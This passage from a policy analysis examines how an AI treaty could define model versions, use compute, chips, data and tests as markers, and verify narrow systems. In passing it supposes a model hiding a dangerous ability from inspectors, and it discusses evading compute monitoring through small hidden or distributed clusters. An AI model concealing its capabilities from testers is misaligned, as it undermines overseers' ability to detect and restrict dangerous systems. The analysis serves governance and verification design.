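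The parties would also have to define what counts as a version of a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that European law does not clearly define what an AI model is or how much modification creates a new one. A treaty could count models as one type if their developers started from the same weights.

The rule works well when applied from a parent model to the systems built on it. If tests show that a general model can break into computer networks, a convoy planner built on that model should count as having the same ability, because fine-tuning rarely removes abilities. The planner's owner could try to prove otherwise with a relearning test.

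The rule works less well from child to parent. If a laboratory gave a harmless language model a prohibited ability by training it on secret virology data, the rule, applied literally, would also cover the original model and every translator and medical assistant built on it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) would go some way towards this, because its definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" system includes any that somebody could modify into a dangerous one. But with enough data and computation, somebody could modify almost any language model that way. The parties could limit the rule to abilities that a developer can add easily, for instance with public data and less than 0.1% of the original training compute.

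A rule based on descent also misses distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this can produce comparable abilities with much less compute. The new model shares no weights with the old one, so inspectors would need training records to connect them.

Routine updates need a lighter procedure. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that tests of one fine-tuned model don't describe the next one, even when the developer uses the same recipe. It also describes how the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device along with a plan for future changes. The maker can then retrain the device's software without a new application if it follows the plan and meets preset criteria. An army could get similar approval to update its convoy planner's maps, with a short retest after each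 update.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. A student in a country outside the treaty could publish a fine-tuned version with a prohibited ability, which would immediately put every party using the original in breach. A rival could do this on purpose. The model could not be recalled, since the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and anyone could have a copy. Scher and colleagues accept this limit for the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which have open weights. As with these older models, a type rule could restrict further training without banning possession. It could also limit large-scale use.

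The type rule also gives owners a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since they could lose a whole family of products over one bad result. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed similarly worried that companies might understate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. An AI treaty could reverse the incentive by presuming that any untested model above a certain size has the dangerous ability in question. Testing would then be the only way to escape the restrictions. Owners would still prefer a weak test, so someone else should design it.

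### Compute, chips, data and outputs as markers

Test scores are only one possible marker:

| Marker | When it is available | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | During and after training | What a system can do | Inspectors can miss hidden or later abilities |
| Training compute | Before training | Roughly how capable a general model may be | Says almost nothing about breadth |
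| Chip monitoring | Before and during training | Whether known sites keep to a compute limit | Small or hidden sites |
| Training data | Before training | Which subjects a system could have learned | No standard measure, and owners guard it closely |
| Input and output limits | Before and after training | What users can ask of a system | Says little about skill, and owners may be able to remove the limits |

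MIRI relies on compute because a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. Barnett, who works at MIRI, explains that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and that its owner may be unable to prove to other states that it has deleted every copy. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, which makes them less likely to cross a compute limit by accident.

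This argument is strong if a single violation could be catastrophic, as MIRI believes it could be with superintelligence. It is weaker for a drug-design system that turns out to have some legal knowledge, because the parties could still restrict that system after testing it.

The case against compute is that it tracks capability loosely. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 language models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, but only 32% of the differences in scores across all 809. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit, could therefore match a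 less efficient one from the same company trained with about 4 × 10^25.

Compute is therefore a fairly good marker for the most powerful general models but a poor one for smaller models. All 809 models in the study were language models, so the results don't help separate narrow systems from general ones.

Compute limits also become outdated. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to between 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^22 within a year to keep the same level of ability out of reach. Proposals also differ on the initial limit. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with specific limits, which would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

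Another gap is the compute that a model uses after training, which Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the main threshold regimes covers. Ansari also rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Fifteen already have some commercial basis, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

To enforce a compute limit, the parties have to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring can work at known sites, where inspectors can switch off the power as a last resort. They are less hopeful about finding hidden sites. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips by its large cooling equipment, if the owner doesn't disguise it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100, the whole facility fits in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to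 100,000 chips could escape notice if the owner tries to hide it.

That leaves a serious gap. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster its draft leaves unmonitored, would take 730 days to reach its training limit of 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 chips would take about 12 days. Real training runs are slower, but a site too small to find reliably could still break the limit within weeks. A developer could also split the work between many small clusters. According to a simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), 625 clusters below the monitoring limit could match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which was 38 times MIRI's training limit.

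Training data is more useful for judging a system's breadth, if inspectors can confirm that the records are complete. But Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who say there is no objective or standard way to measure the amount and quality of data. The MIRI draft would make developers give officials supervised access to all code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, which many would resist.

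Limits on inputs and outputs are the easiest to check, but they are good evidence that a system is narrow only when they come from the model itself. The convoy planner's limits come from its form, so they are not good evidence. Even limits in the model itself don't show how dangerous a system is within its own field.

### Using compute to decide what to test

Compute gives an earlier warning than tests but is a rougher and less relevant measure, so several proposals use it to select models and then use tests to assess them. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues disagreed about how much weight compute should have, but widely agreed that it should not alone determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

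The EU's AI Act considers both compute and capabilities. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk because of what it can do, even if it falls below the compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the automatic threshold. A rule based only on compute or only on the breadth of a model's outputs would miss ESM3, because it used modest compute and its outputs are specialised. Using the Commission's power still requires showing that ESM3 is general-purpose. A treaty could avoid this requirement by applying its caps on dangerous abilities to narrow systems too.

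The most developed international version is the conditional AI safety treaty. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, introduced it in a 2024 article for *TIME*, reposted as *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would set that threshold.

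Scholefield and colleagues turned this into a set of provisions. The institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. Public testers with access to a model's internal workings would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during development. If the developer could not convince them that the risk was acceptable, its government would have to pause the work. Developers would also face audits of their security and management. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, with no exemption for an international laboratory.

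Testing during development partly answers MIRI's objection that test results come too late, because inspectors could stop a run when the first signs of a dangerous ability appeared. Testing would not help if the ability emerged between two tests or the model hid it. The conditional treaty lets a developer continue training for as long as the testers are satisfied, while the MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, even after a good result, unless officials grant an exception.

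The 2024 article says that AI suitable for a single task, such as climate modelling or finding new medicines, would be unaffected. Neither version explains how a developer would prove that a system was of this kind. A treaty could fill the gap by putting the drug-design system through these steps:

1. The owner reports the planned training compute, which is above the threshold for testing.
2. The owner declares the system narrow and gives inspectors its training records and a list of its inputs and outputs.
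3. Inspectors test the system outside its declared domain for breadth, and inside it for any capped ability.
4. If they flag it, they fine-tune it and test again, while restrictions apply.
5. If the second test confirms the ability, the type rule extends the result to the system's other versions.

A compute trigger would miss small systems with dangerous skills, such as the drug-design software that generated designs for nerve agents in 2022. For biology and chemistry, the parties would need to set the trigger much lower or apply the rule regardless of compute.

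General systems would face a stricter standard. The 2024 article suggests allowing them if the developer can show that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002% a year, which it describes as the safety threshold for nuclear reactors. Tests alone could not establish a figure that low, because inspectors would need about 150,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of it. In the worked example, a cleared system had a 2.3% chance of having the prohibited ability. To keep the annual risk below 0.002%, fewer than about one in 1,100 systems with that ability could lead to a loss of control each year, and no capability test measures that rate.

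The parties would also have to revise the rule as AI changed. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General can change a compute threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China could each block that approval, so a revised threshold that covered one side's new system could lapse.
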